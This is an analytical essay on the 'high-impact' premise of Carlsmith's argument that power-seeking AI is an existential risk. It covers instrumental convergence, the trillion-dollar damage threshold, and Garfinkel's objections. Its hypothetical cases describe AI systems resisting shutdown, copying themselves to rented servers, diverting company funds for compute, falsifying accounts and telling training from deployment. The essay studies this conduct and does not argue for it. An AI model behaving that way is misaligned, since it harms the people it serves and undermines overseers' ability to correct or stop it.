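# Would misaligned AI systems seek power on a trillion-dollar scale? How to assess the fourth premise of Carlsmith's argument

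## The six-premise argument and where the fourth premise stands

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that AI systems with the wrong objectives will gain and keep power over people, until humanity permanently loses control of its future. Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the most carefully laid out versions of the argument for taking this possibility seriously, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. He split the argument into six premises and put a probability on each, so that readers who disagreed could point to the step where their disagreement began. Critics also use this version, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that its central steps have good support but works from it as a leading formulation in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026).

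The report was part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" research project. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post inviting comments on it, Carlsmith described the report's views as rough, unstable, and his own rather than the institution's. He also warned readers that he was already worried about these questions, as were most of the people he discussed them with most often.

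### The six premises and their numbers

The argument ends in an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in taking this to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. All six premises concern the period up to 2070, a date he chose so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. In the table, "APS system" stands for a certain kind of advanced AI agent, defined below. Each entry in the last column is the product of the credences up to and including that row.

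| | Premise, in plain words | Credence (2021) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways when in use than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
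| 4 | Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways that together do great damage, say more than $1 trillion. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 4 is the high-impact premise, and premise 5 the disempowerment premise.

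A credence is the strength of a person's belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 100%. Someone with a credence of 65% in rain tomorrow thinks rain is a little less than twice as likely as a dry day. A credence about a one-off event decades away isn't based on a measured frequency, and two well-informed people can hold quite different credences without either having made a mistake in arithmetic. Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". He gave them anyway because people who use a phrase like "significant risk" can't tell how much they disagree.

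Each credence after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 65% for the high-impact premise is therefore the probability that some APS systems will seek power and do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars, if people can build such systems and have strong reasons to, and if safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive. Carlsmith's probability that all of this will happen by 2070 is the product of the first four credences, about 13.5%. The two numbers are easy to confuse, but 65% is almost five times as large.

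Someone can therefore think premise 3 very unlikely and still give premise 4, the high-impact premise, 90%. The doubt about premise 3 is already included in that premise's own probability, and counting it again would make the total too low. Thorstad drops the conditions when he restates the argument, and says so, but anyone estimating the probability of premise 4 has to restore them. This is harder than it sounds, because it means imagining a world where three contestable premises are true and asking what else would be true there. Carlsmith lists failing to do this properly among the ways a chain of premises can mislead.

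The six credences multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that involve power-seeking but don't fit all six premises, such as those caused by systems that don't meet his definition. The low and high values he thought defensible for the individual premises gave totals from roughly 1% to roughly 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind that day.

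In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so the report's 65% for premise 4 dates from 2021, and he may no longer hold it. The other five credences multiply to about 7.9%, so even certainty about premise 4 could not have raised the product above 10%. He must also have raised his credence in at least one other premise, or his allowance for scenarios that the six premises don't cover.

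The wording of the fourth premise has changed less than the total. Thorstad takes his statement of the argument from a version Carlsmith published in 2025, in which the premise is that "some such misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways". The abstract of the 2021 report has the same words.

Carlsmith's argument can also be made without a separate high-impact premise. In an appendix, he tried a version with only three premises: people can build APS systems (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and deployed unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The total again comes to about 5%, though this is weak confirmation, since he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions. The last premise of the short version includes the high-impact premise as a stage on the way to disempowerment. The six-premise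 version lists that stage separately because disempowerment may not follow. Carlsmith estimates that, if the high-impact premise comes true, there is a 60% chance that people stop the problem before it becomes a permanent loss of human control.

### Which systems the argument is about

The letters APS stand for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, and a system has to have all three properties to count.

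A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system need not be better than people at most things, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately set this bar lower than what people usually mean by human-level AI or superintelligence. He accepted that some systems above it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. In a talk to Harvard Effective Altruism in March 2022, he described the same property as being powerful enough to be dangerous if things go wrong, which is a stronger condition. Reading premise 4 with that condition in mind assumes part of what has to be shown.

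Agentic planning means that a system uses a model of the world to make plans, and carries them out in pursuit of objectives. A clear example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also qualifies, because it looks ahead through possible moves and picks the ones that lead toward winning. A thermostat doesn't qualify, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, if it doesn't write the plan to advance an objective of its own. The objectives can be short-term and can change with the circumstances, and the system need not plan all the time or maximize anything in the mathematical sense.

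Strategic awareness requires a model of the world broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the physical environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests that the system should be able to work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and that it should use this understanding when it plans. AlphaGo fails this test because it models only the game of Go.

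The argument includes the second and third properties because it depends on incentives to seek power. A system without objectives has no use for power, and a system with no understanding of its situation can't recognize that power would be useful.

### From misbehavior to power-seeking

Misaligned behavior is behavior that the designers did not intend and that comes from problems with the system's objectives. The second condition excludes plain incompetence. If a trading system tries to make money for its owners but misjudges a stock, the owners did not intend the resulting loss, but the system had the right objective. Carlsmith compares incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee, perhaps a very capable one, stealing from the company.

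Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous way to tell when a system's behavior is due to a problem with its objectives rather than some other fault. The word "intended" is also imprecise. Suppose a company thinks it quite likely that its system will seize power in some unwanted way, and deploys it regardless. Carlsmith counts the result as unintended, though he admits that this choice isn't especially principled. The choice matters for the high-impact premise because it includes damage from knowingly reckless deployment as well as damage that developers didn't foresee.

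Most misaligned behavior does not threaten humanity's future. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that controls an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain kinds of storm. This behavior is misaligned and may be very harmful to the people of town B. But the harm is limited by how much control over the grid the designers gave the system, and nothing in the example suggests that the system would interfere with engineers who came to fix it.

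The same system, with the same flawed objective, might instead break into outside computers to get more processing power, so that it can better calculate how to get electricity to town A. Or it might resist when the engineers try to take it off the grid. Either would be misaligned power-seeking, which is an active effort to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. "Power" here means roughly anything that would help many different agents with many different aims, such as money, computing resources, influence over people or continued operation. Carlsmith's other examples include making unauthorized backup copies and misleading people about the system's goals.

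The two cases differ in how hard the problem is to contain. Carlsmith compares the first to a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination spreads and is very hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up. A power-seeking agent might, and it might also be better at planning than they are.

A flawed objective does not have to lead an AI system to seek power. Carlsmith describes a version of the grid system that plans cleverly to favor town A but never considers plans that involve gaining power. He expects such cases to be exceptions because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek power, since power helps with most goals.

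A system is practically PS-misaligned ("PS" stands for power-seeking) if it would engage in misaligned power-seeking on at least one of the inputs it will in fact receive. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended. A system that would engage in misaligned power-seeking only on inputs it never receives counts as practically PS-aligned.

The standard is modest, and whether a system meets it depends partly on its users. Carlsmith contrasts it with full PS-alignment, which requires a system to refrain from misaligned power-seeking on every input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe. The same software might meet the modest standard in a closely monitored laboratory but fail it after a company in a hurry connects it to the internet and the company's bank accounts. Developers can try to give a system better objectives, but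 they can also limit what it can do or control the situations it encounters.

According to premise 3, practically PS-aligned systems will be harder to build than practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. This doesn't establish that the misaligned systems would cause a trillion dollars of damage, because misaligned power-seeking can be trivial. In one of the report's examples, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, a robot police officer pins down the wrong person but otherwise does as it is told. The fourth premise, about high-impact power-seeking, requires that people deploy such systems, that the systems encounter inputs on which they seek power, and that together they do enormous damage before anyone stops them.

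## What the premise claims, and what it takes for granted

People who give the high-impact premise very different probabilities may have different claims in mind. Carlsmith admitted that he hadn't worded his premises as precisely as prediction markets require. He invited others to write tighter versions, but warned that a very precise version can leave out scenarios that ought to count. Anyone assessing the premise has to decide what would make it true before giving it a probability.

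### The wording

In Carlsmith's final list, the fourth premise is that by 2070 "some deployed APS systems will be exposed to inputs where they seek power" in ways that are both "misaligned and high-impact". He explains "high-impact" as "say, collectively causing >$1 trillion 2021-dollars of damage".

Because the premise is only about "some" systems, it can be true even if most developers are careful and most systems behave well, as long as the exceptions do enough damage.

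Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point where a system leaves the laboratory and gains real influence in the world. A system that only gives advice has this kind of influence if people follow the advice. He treats deployment as a single moment, though he notes that it is often gradual. He uses the term "unintentional deployment" for cases where a system breaks out of its training environment and gains power in the world, so damage by an escaped system seems to count toward premise 4. An assessor who leaves such cases out is judging a narrower claim and should expect to reach a lower probability.

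The damage has to come from misaligned power-seeking. This excludes disasters in which people use obedient AI systems to do harm. It also excludes those in which a system with flawed objectives does harm, however costly, without trying to gain or keep power.

"Collectively" means that the damage is added up across systems. Carlsmith thought that many uncoordinated systems could together produce a catastrophe that no single system or deployment decision had caused.

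The 2070 deadline applies to doing the damage as well as to building the systems. If the first APS systems appear in 2030, they have forty years to do a trillion dollars of damage, but if they appear in 2065, they have five. Someone's views on timing therefore affect premise 4 as well as premise 1. Carlsmith notes that a later cutoff would raise his estimates.

The word "say" marks the trillion dollars as an example of high impact, not a sharp boundary. Nobody's view of AI risk should depend on whether the damage came to $900 billion or $1.1 trillion. But dropping the figure changes the claim. In an appendix, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's premises with its own related claims, though it notes that the two sets are not identical. Its counterpart to premise 4 is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals, with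 no mention of damage. A single system that made one unauthorized copy of itself could make that claim true. Someone might reasonably assign a 95% probability to that claim and only 30% to premise 4.

### How much a trillion dollars is

Carlsmith compares the $1 trillion threshold to the costs of three disasters. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident about $770 billion. For Covid-19 in the United States, he cites an estimate of about $16 trillion by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. He describes the threshold as about six Katrinas. It is also about 1.3 Chernobyls, or one-sixteenth of the American cost of Covid-19.

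The trillion-dollar threshold is far more than an ordinary product failure costs. Carlsmith puts the direct cost of the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in canceled orders, so the threshold is about fifty times the direct cost of even that well-known failure.

A trillion dollars of damage is far less than the loss of human control over the future. Covid-19 cost sixteen times as much in one country, and people remained in charge of that country. Premise 5 covers the loss of control, so an assessor who imagines machines ruling the world when judging premise 4 will probably give premise 4 too low a probability.

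### What premise 3 already grants

Assessors estimate the probability of premise 4 on the assumption that premise 3 is true, so they can't lower that probability by arguing that power-seeking systems will be rare or hard to make.

The assessor also cannot lower the premise's probability on the grounds that a deployed system might never receive an input that triggers its power-seeking, because such a system counts as practically PS-aligned.

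Premise 3 leaves open how much power the systems would seek and whether people would stop them in time. It also leaves open whether people would use them at all, because it only describes what would happen "if deployed". Carlsmith argues by analogy that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, not to keep dying in crashes.

Doubts about motivation are the easiest to assign to the wrong premise. As Thorstad points out, the leading arguments for premises 3 and 4 both depend on instrumental convergence. The argument for premise 3 is that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would *not* be valuable, and the argument for premise 4 is that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. Someone who doubts instrumental convergence has a reason to doubt both premises, and may count the same doubt twice by lowering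 the probability of each.

Suppose an assessor would assign 60% each to premises 3 and 4, or 36% to both together, if she were sure that systems with flawed objectives tend to seek power. But she thinks there is a 50% chance that training will remove this tendency altogether. If it does, premise 3 is false, so her credence in premise 3 falls to 30%. Her credence in premise 4 stays at 60%, because premise 4 assumes that premise 3 is true and so that the tendency survived. The product is now 18%. If she halved her credence in premise 4 as well, she would count the same doubt twice and get 9%.

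Much of the doubt about the *degree* of power-seeking, by contrast, does belong in premise 4. Thorstad observes that most people want money, few would rob a bank to get it, and very few seek control over humanity. Premise 3 could be true even if AI systems sought only small gains, like an employee who pads an expense account. But Thorstad mainly disputes a much stronger claim, that AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Premise 4 doesn't require this, because a system could do a trillion dollars of damage while seeking far less than control over everyone. A reader whom Thorstad convinces should therefore lower their probability for premise 5 more than for premise 4.

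The opposite mistake is to accept premise 3 without considering what else its truth would imply. If premise 3 is true, then years of work on training methods have failed to make safe systems nearly as easy to build as unsafe ones. That would be evidence that developers understand their systems less well, and it would make serious failures more likely. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that a later survey addressed this mistake by asking forecasters with strong track records whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from estimating the chance of catastrophe directly.

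An assessor can run the same check on premise 4 alone. Carlsmith's credences in the first three premises multiply to 20.8%. Someone might share those credences but directly estimate only a 5% chance that AI power-seeking will cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Together, these figures imply a credence of about 24% in premise 4. If the same person has assigned premise 4 60%, at least one of these numbers is wrong.

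### Motivation, capability and opportunity

What premise 3 leaves open, together with what the first two premises leave open, falls under three headings.

| | The question for premise 4 | What premises 1 to 3 already settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Do the systems' objectives and way of planning favor seeking power on a large scale? | Systems that would seek some power in use are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't. | Whether they would seek enough to do great harm. |
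| Capability | Could one system, or many together, do harm on that scale against the defenses of the time? | The systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. | Whether this is enough against defenders who also have advanced AI. |
| Opportunity | Do people deploy the systems, expose them to the relevant inputs and fail to stop them in time? | There are strong incentives to build APS systems, and unsafe ones look attractive to deploy. | Whether people give in to the attraction, and whether they correct the results. |

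Premise 4 is true only if the answer is yes in all three rows for at least some systems. A few systems with large ambitions, enough skill and careless owners would be sufficient.

Capability and opportunity can be hard to tell apart, since both involve human defenses. If a system gets into a bank's computers because it is better at hacking than the bank's security staff, that is capability, but if it gets in because the bank switched off its monitoring to save money, that is opportunity.

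The three aren't independent either. Carlsmith argues that a weaker system has more reason to cooperate with people, because it has less chance of getting and keeping power. The same objectives could therefore produce good behavior in a weak system and a grab for power in a strong one. An assessor who gives each row its own probability has to estimate capability, or at least assume a level of it, before judging motivation.

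### The reasons for 65% and for 35%

Carlsmith starts his case for 65% from premises 2 and 3. If both are true, he thinks people are likely to be building systems that would seek power once deployed, and at least some of those people will be tempted to deploy them. Many companies and governments will face this choice, and some will be much less cautious than others. He is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. He also doubts that those who take the risks will suffer all the harm that results, especially since he thinks the greatest harm would be to the long-term future. He expects the less responsible actors to use the systems first and the others to feel pressure to follow so that they aren't left behind.

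Almost all of this concerns opportunity. Carlsmith gets the motivation from premise 3, and when he explains the 65%, he doesn't argue that the systems would be *able* to do a trillion dollars of damage. Elsewhere in the report he discusses how they might do it, mostly by listing possible mechanisms and warning about the obstacles to each. A reader who mainly doubts the systems' capability therefore has reason to weigh that doubt separately, rather than assume the 65% already includes a detailed answer to it.

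For the remaining 35%, the probability that the premise is false, Carlsmith gives three reasons:

- He expects a good number of warning shots, meaning misaligned power-seeking by comparatively weak systems that people notice and can correct, before any failure on this scale. The premise can then be true only if people didn't respond well enough.
- The systems may have limited time horizons or limited capabilities. A system that cares only about the next hour has little use for power that takes a year to build up.
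- Damage on the scale of trillions of dollars is a major mistake, and people have strong reasons to prevent it, including market pressure, regulation, self-interest and concern for others.

Two of Carlsmith's three reasons, the warning shots and the incentives to prevent huge losses, concern opportunity. The third, the limits on the systems themselves, concerns both motivation and capability, since short time horizons weaken motivation and limited skills reduce capability. Carlsmith doesn't divide the 35% among his reasons, so we can't tell from the count alone how heavily he weighted each one.

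Carlsmith's estimate for premise 3, not premise 4, accounts for the possibility that training removes the tendency to seek power. He thinks it plausible that selecting strongly against observable power-seeking during training "goes a long way", which is one reason he gives premise 3 only 40%.

Carlsmith's uncertainty about premise 4 is therefore largely about how people will act. He could change his estimate a lot after learning something about regulators or competition between companies, even if he learned nothing new about AI systems. Someone who expects the systems to have modest ambitions disagrees with him about a different part of the premise, even if their estimates are similar.

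### What an assessor still has to settle

The wording leaves some questions open, and different answers can move a probability by a good deal.

The premise is harder to apply to slow, scattered harm. Suppose AI systems that divert money for their own purposes cost the world economy $25 billion a year from 2030 to 2070, for a total of $1 trillion. Few people would call any single year's losses a catastrophe. The total still meets Carlsmith's threshold, because he counts damage collectively and sets no limit on the number of years before 2070, but the harm is less clearly "high-impact". An assessor can reasonably count it, but should then give premise 5 a lower probability, because gradual theft is much less likely to lead to human disempowerment than a sudden crisis with the same total cost.

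Harm will often have both human and AI causes. Carlsmith expects that a power-seeking system might pay, persuade or threaten people, and the damage these helpers do is part of the system's power-seeking. If a criminal tells a system to steal and it obeys, that is misuse and doesn't count. For cases in between, a workable test is to estimate how much of the harm would have occurred even if the system had had the objectives its designers intended, and count only the rest.

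Carlsmith also doesn't define "damage". His comparison with Covid-19 suggests a broad measure, since repairs make up little of a pandemic's cost. If the measure includes deaths and an assessor values each life lost at $10 million, 100,000 deaths reach the threshold even with no damage to property. Counting everything that victims lose to theft could overstate the damage, because the stolen money still exists and the world may lose much less than the victims do. The benefits of AI shouldn't be subtracted from the harm, because economic growth could then offset almost any disaster.

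People's response will have costs too. Carlsmith mentions the possibility that a system makes so many copies of itself that removing them would require shutting down the internet. Cleanup is normally part of the cost of a disaster, so the cost of that shutdown should count. If a government bans a profitable technology after a minor incident, the lost profits are better left out. Counting them could make the premise true even when people corrected the problem quickly and successfully.

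If humanity lost control to AI systems within days, with no earlier trillion-dollar accident, premise 4 would still be true. Premise 5 is that some of the power-seeking described in premise 4 grows until it permanently disempowers humanity, so a takeover has to make both premises true. An assessor who applies premise 4 only to disasters that people survive would leave sudden takeovers out of the product of the probabilities and get too low a total.

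Carlsmith also allows that a system might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. Such a takeover might cause no damage measurable in dollars until it was complete. In that case, it makes sense to judge the system's behavior by whether it is "high-impact" and treat the dollar figure as an illustration, as Carlsmith intended.

### Three invented cases

A hypothetical company uses an APS system to manage farmland across a continent. The designers wanted healthy harvests for decades to come, but the system learned to aim for the heaviest harvest each year, and it ruins the soil, causing $2 trillion in losses. It never hides its records, and it stops as soon as the company tells it to. Its behavior is misaligned and the damage is twice the threshold, but the case doesn't make premise 4 true because the system doesn't try to gain or keep power in ways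 its designers didn't intend.

A criminal gang gets hold of an APS system and orders it to attack payment networks. It obeys, and the attacks cost $700 billion. The gang then tries to shut the system down, but it has goals of its own. It copies itself to rented servers and pays for them with further attacks, which do another $500 billion in damage. The total is $1.2 trillion, but $700 billion of that came from misuse and only $500 billion from misaligned power-seeking. This case therefore falls short of $1 trillion unless other systems make up the difference.

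In a hypothetical case, four thousand companies use the same AI purchasing agent. Each copy diverts company money to buy computing power for itself and falsifies the accounts to avoid being switched off. The average company loses $300 million over six years. None of them notices until an auditor compares several companies' accounts, and the companies then remove every copy within a month. The losses add up to $1.2 trillion, all of it from misaligned power-seeking by deployed systems. Premise 4 is true in this case, although no company suffers a historic disaster and people never come close to losing control.

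## Motivation: would misaligned systems seek power on a large scale?

Premise 3 leaves open how much power misaligned systems would seek. A system that inflates its own computing budget and a system that empties payment networks are both practically PS-misaligned, but the first kind would have to be extremely common to do enough damage to matter for the high-impact premise. The main reason to expect AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, so an assessor has to check whether that argument gives them a motive to seek it on a large enough scale.

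### The argument from instrumental convergence

Carlsmith begins with an APS system that makes plans in pursuit of a flawed objective. Such a system has a reason to seek power, and because it is strategically aware, it can recognize this reason and act on it. He concludes that if an APS system misbehaves in this way on some inputs, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways on some inputs too.

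He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. The more options an agent has, the more likely it is to have one that it likes a lot, whatever its preferences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, listed some forms that seeking power can take. An agent has reason to stay in existence, prevent changes to its objectives, become more capable, develop better technology and acquire resources. The electrical grid system that favors town A illustrates the first two, because it can't keep favoring town A if engineers disconnect it or retrain it to supply both towns.

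Carlsmith condenses the argument into a conditional prediction. We should expect a system to seek power in a given situation if:

- the system would be planning there in pursuit of a problematic objective;
- seeking power there would promote that objective;
- the models it uses in planning put it in a position to recognize this.

He presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false, and says it is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. The prediction holds only if "planning" and "strategic awareness" are defined fairly demandingly. A system that plans in short bursts, or that knows a great deal about the world but rarely uses that knowledge to decide what to do, might meet loose definitions of both terms and still not behave as predicted.

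The argument can also be made without these terms. If a system reliably produces some result across many complicated situations, we can expect it to do so in a new one, and if power would help it there, we can expect it to seek power. Carlsmith admits that this is less convincing when developers have trained the system to produce the result *without* visible power-seeking, as any sensible developer would.

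Carlsmith's main empirical example comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents in a world with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. The agents got no reward for touching the objects, but the hiders learned to barricade their room with blocks, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp in their own room before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith concedes that it isn't clear how much planning was involved, and that the trainers weren't trying to discourage the behavior. The game also contained very little worth taking, so we can't infer from it how much the agents would have taken in a richer world.

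### How much each system would have to seek

None of the three conditions in Carlsmith's prediction includes an amount. The high-impact premise does, but it counts the damage from all systems together, so enough systems with the same minor motive could reach that amount without any of them having large ambitions.

AI systems are more likely than people to share a motive. Carlsmith (2025) notes that copies with the same weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) are highly correlated in their alignment. A bank with a thousand human tellers may employ two or three thieves. If the tellers were all copies of one person, the bank would probably employ close to none or close to a thousand.

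The damage can also be much larger than the gain. Thieves who strip copper cable from a railway sell it for a small fraction of what the delays cost everyone else. Similarly, a system that shut down a hospital network to get $10 million worth of computing time could do far more than $10 million of damage.

Even a modest motive, though, has to outweigh any aversion the system has to causing serious harm, as well as the risks the system sees in seeking power.

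Carlsmith argues that whether agents seek power depends on how hard it is to get. Humans plan and understand what power is good for, but most don't devote their lives to getting it. For most people, it makes little sense to try to start a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and the chance of success is small. But most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, even though they would like to have the money just as much in both cases. Modest behavior by an agent with few opportunities is therefore poor evidence of what it would do if power became easy to get. Power might be very easy to get for a system that could break into a bank's computers as easily as a person crosses a street.

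However, picking up a check hurts nobody, so the example leaves out one kind of reason not to take power. In his bank robbery example, Thorstad attributes his own reluctance to concern for other people, fairness and the law, not to fear of getting caught. Making power easier to get does not affect that kind of reluctance. The analogy gives us good reason to expect AI systems to take power that is easy to get if doing so is acceptable by their own standards, but much less reason to expect this if it isn't.

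### What could keep the motive small

Carlsmith gives short time horizons as one reason to doubt the premise. If a system has ten minutes to finish a coding task, more computing power might help it, but it may not have time to break into another company's servers and use them. Carlsmith expects systems with short-term ("myopic") objectives to have weaker incentives to deceive people or hoard resources, since the benefits usually come later.

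He sees two problems with relying on this. People will want to automate long-term projects, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments. And training may give systems long-term objectives that developers didn't ask for, especially if the tasks involve many steps in sequence. A very capable system could also do a lot of harm in a short time.

His 2025 essay is a little more reassuring. He sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the unlimited future, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to make seizing resources on a large scale worthwhile. His examples of longer tasks are helping a company grow over five years and managing a retirement portfolio. Five years may be too short for an agent seeking lasting control of the world, but it is long enough to do a trillion dollars of damage. Limited horizons should therefore lower an assessor's probability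 for the disempowerment premise more than for the high-impact premise.

Some objectives are also easy to satisfy. Suppose a system could quietly steal $1 million worth of computing time with a 95% chance of success, or $1 billion worth with a 10% chance. If it values every dollar equally, the expected gain is $950,000 from the small theft and $100 million from the large one, so it prefers the large one. But if it has no use for more than $2 million, the expected gain from the large theft is only $200,000, and it prefers the small one. Carlsmith mentions giving systems objectives that benefit less from additional resources as a possible safety measure. The protection is incomplete, because a system with a modest goal may still want extra resources to make sure nobody stops it.

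Third, training might instill a habit of never considering plans that involve seeking power. Carlsmith hopes it would, but calls this "a delicate dance" because the system would have to use a detailed and accurate model of the world to pursue a flawed objective, while consistently overlooking one of the most useful facts in that model. People rarely consider murder as a way to solve their problems, but he points out that murder usually wouldn't solve them. Where it regularly would, he expects people to consider it more often.

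Such a habit is harder to trust at a large scale. During training, developers can offer a system small temptations, such as a password left in a file, and penalize it for using them. They can only simulate a chance to take over a payment network, and Carlsmith warns that a sophisticated system might distinguish training from the real world because it has much more influence in the real world. Developers therefore have the least direct evidence about the behavior that matters most to the high-impact premise.

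The last limit is the risk of failure, which human institutions rely on constantly. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. He pays Bob for his work but doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and the law discourages Bob from stealing. These safeguards don't require Bob to care about the company, but they stop working if he becomes good enough at hacking or avoiding detection.

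### Carlsmith's later account

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith admits that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. We have to ask whether seeking power would be a system's best option, given its alternatives and all of its motivations, not just whether power would serve some of those motivations. He sets out three groups of conditions for "going rogue", his term for seeking power in unintended and problematic ways.

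| Conditions | What has to be true of the system |
|---|---|
| Agency | It can make plans, and plans in fact drive its behavior. It sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and it considers at least one plan that involves going rogue. |
| Motivation | It cares to some extent about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough both to gain the power and to use it. |
| Incentive | Taking all its motivations together, its best rogue option is better by its own standards than its best alternative. |

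Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the agency and motivation conditions. Ordinary commercial development will probably supply most of the rest, because companies want AI employees that can plan and finish long projects. He is much less sure about the incentive condition, even for systems far more intelligent than people.

Carlsmith analyzes a system's incentives by comparing its best rogue option with its best non-rogue option. His example is an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting $10 million, after which she would have to leave the country and live under a false name. Her decision depends on how content she is with her life now (satisfaction), how much she wants the money under those conditions (ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition), and how much she fears the consequences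 of failure (failure aversion).

Carlsmith gives no formula, but a simple one shows how these fit together. Let *p* be the chance of success, *A* the value of success to her, *I* the cost to her conscience, *F* the cost of failure and *S* the value of carrying on as normal. If we assume that her conscience troubles her whether or not she succeeds, she steals when

*pA* − *I* − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

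Suppose that *A* is 10, *I* is 1, *F* is 5 and *S* is 2. With an even chance of success, the left side is 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is less than *S*, so she keeps her job. If better hacking skills raise her chance to 90%, the left side is 9 − 1 − 0.5 = 7.5, and she steals. Her values are the same in both cases. But if her conscience were stronger, so that *I* was 8 instead of 1, the left side would be only 0.5 at 90%, and she would stay honest.

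A larger theft usually raises *A*, but it also tends to lower *p* and raise *F*, since people guard large sums more carefully and punish their theft more severely. The best rogue option for many systems may therefore be a small one. A large one is better only if the system is unusually ambitious or the target is unusually easy.

Carlsmith uses this framework to explain why older arguments about AI takeover seemed straightforward. They were about a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such a system would face little risk of failure, and its inhibitions would matter less because it could look for a route they don't rule out. To attempt a takeover, it would only need to see some advantage in ruling the world over its best alternative. The same conclusion is much harder to establish for a system without that overwhelming superiority.

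The high-impact premise doesn't require superiority over the whole world. A system might have no chance of defeating a government but still have a dozen safe ways to drain money from the company that uses it. Within that company, the simple argument applies. If thousands of companies were in the same position, their total losses could be very large.

Some routes to power also carry little risk. The risk of failure does little to deter a system that gains influence by being useful. In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one participant who had focused on violent or unlawful takeovers conceded that the argument didn't address lawful, peaceful ones in which people voluntarily hand over control.

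### Garfinkel's doubts

Ben Garfinkel reviewed a draft of Carlsmith's report and found instrumental convergence its least convincing part. His answers, with Carlsmith's comments inserted, appear in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He accepts that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best plan would involve a harmful grab for power, but he doubts that this is true of the systems people will actually train.

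He imagines a robot that learns from human feedback. Its trainers punish it for anything close to violence and for using the one fire exit in the training building. In a new building, the robot remains nonviolent but walks through other fire exits. It is misaligned, but it has no tendency to seek power. It can consider a violent plan and recognize the benefits, yet still rate the plan very low. Carlsmith found the example useful. He acknowledged that too little concern for fire exits doesn't obviously give a system a reason to seek power, and that flawed goals about outcomes seem more dangerous in this respect than missing rules about conduct.

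Garfinkel objects more broadly to the word "objectives". He considers a couch potato who plans and understands that power is useful, but spends most of the day playing video games. If we describe this person as a set of objectives that each push as hard as possible, his laziness would seem to require an extremely precise balance, like thousands of powerful rockets strapped to an object so that it barely moves. Garfinkel doesn't think human laziness is that fragile. He prefers to talk about a system's behavior and the processes that shape it.

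Carlsmith replied that a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so we should ask what he would do if other kinds of power were as easy to get. He thought it would be harder to build something as harmless as a couch potato that also outperforms people at science, hacking or military strategy. But he granted that some excellent scientists and engineers are rather like couch potatoes in other respects, and that it isn't hard to imagine making them better at their work without making them much more ambitious. I think this concession weakens the rocket picture, though it doesn't show that training will produce systems that are both capable and harmless.

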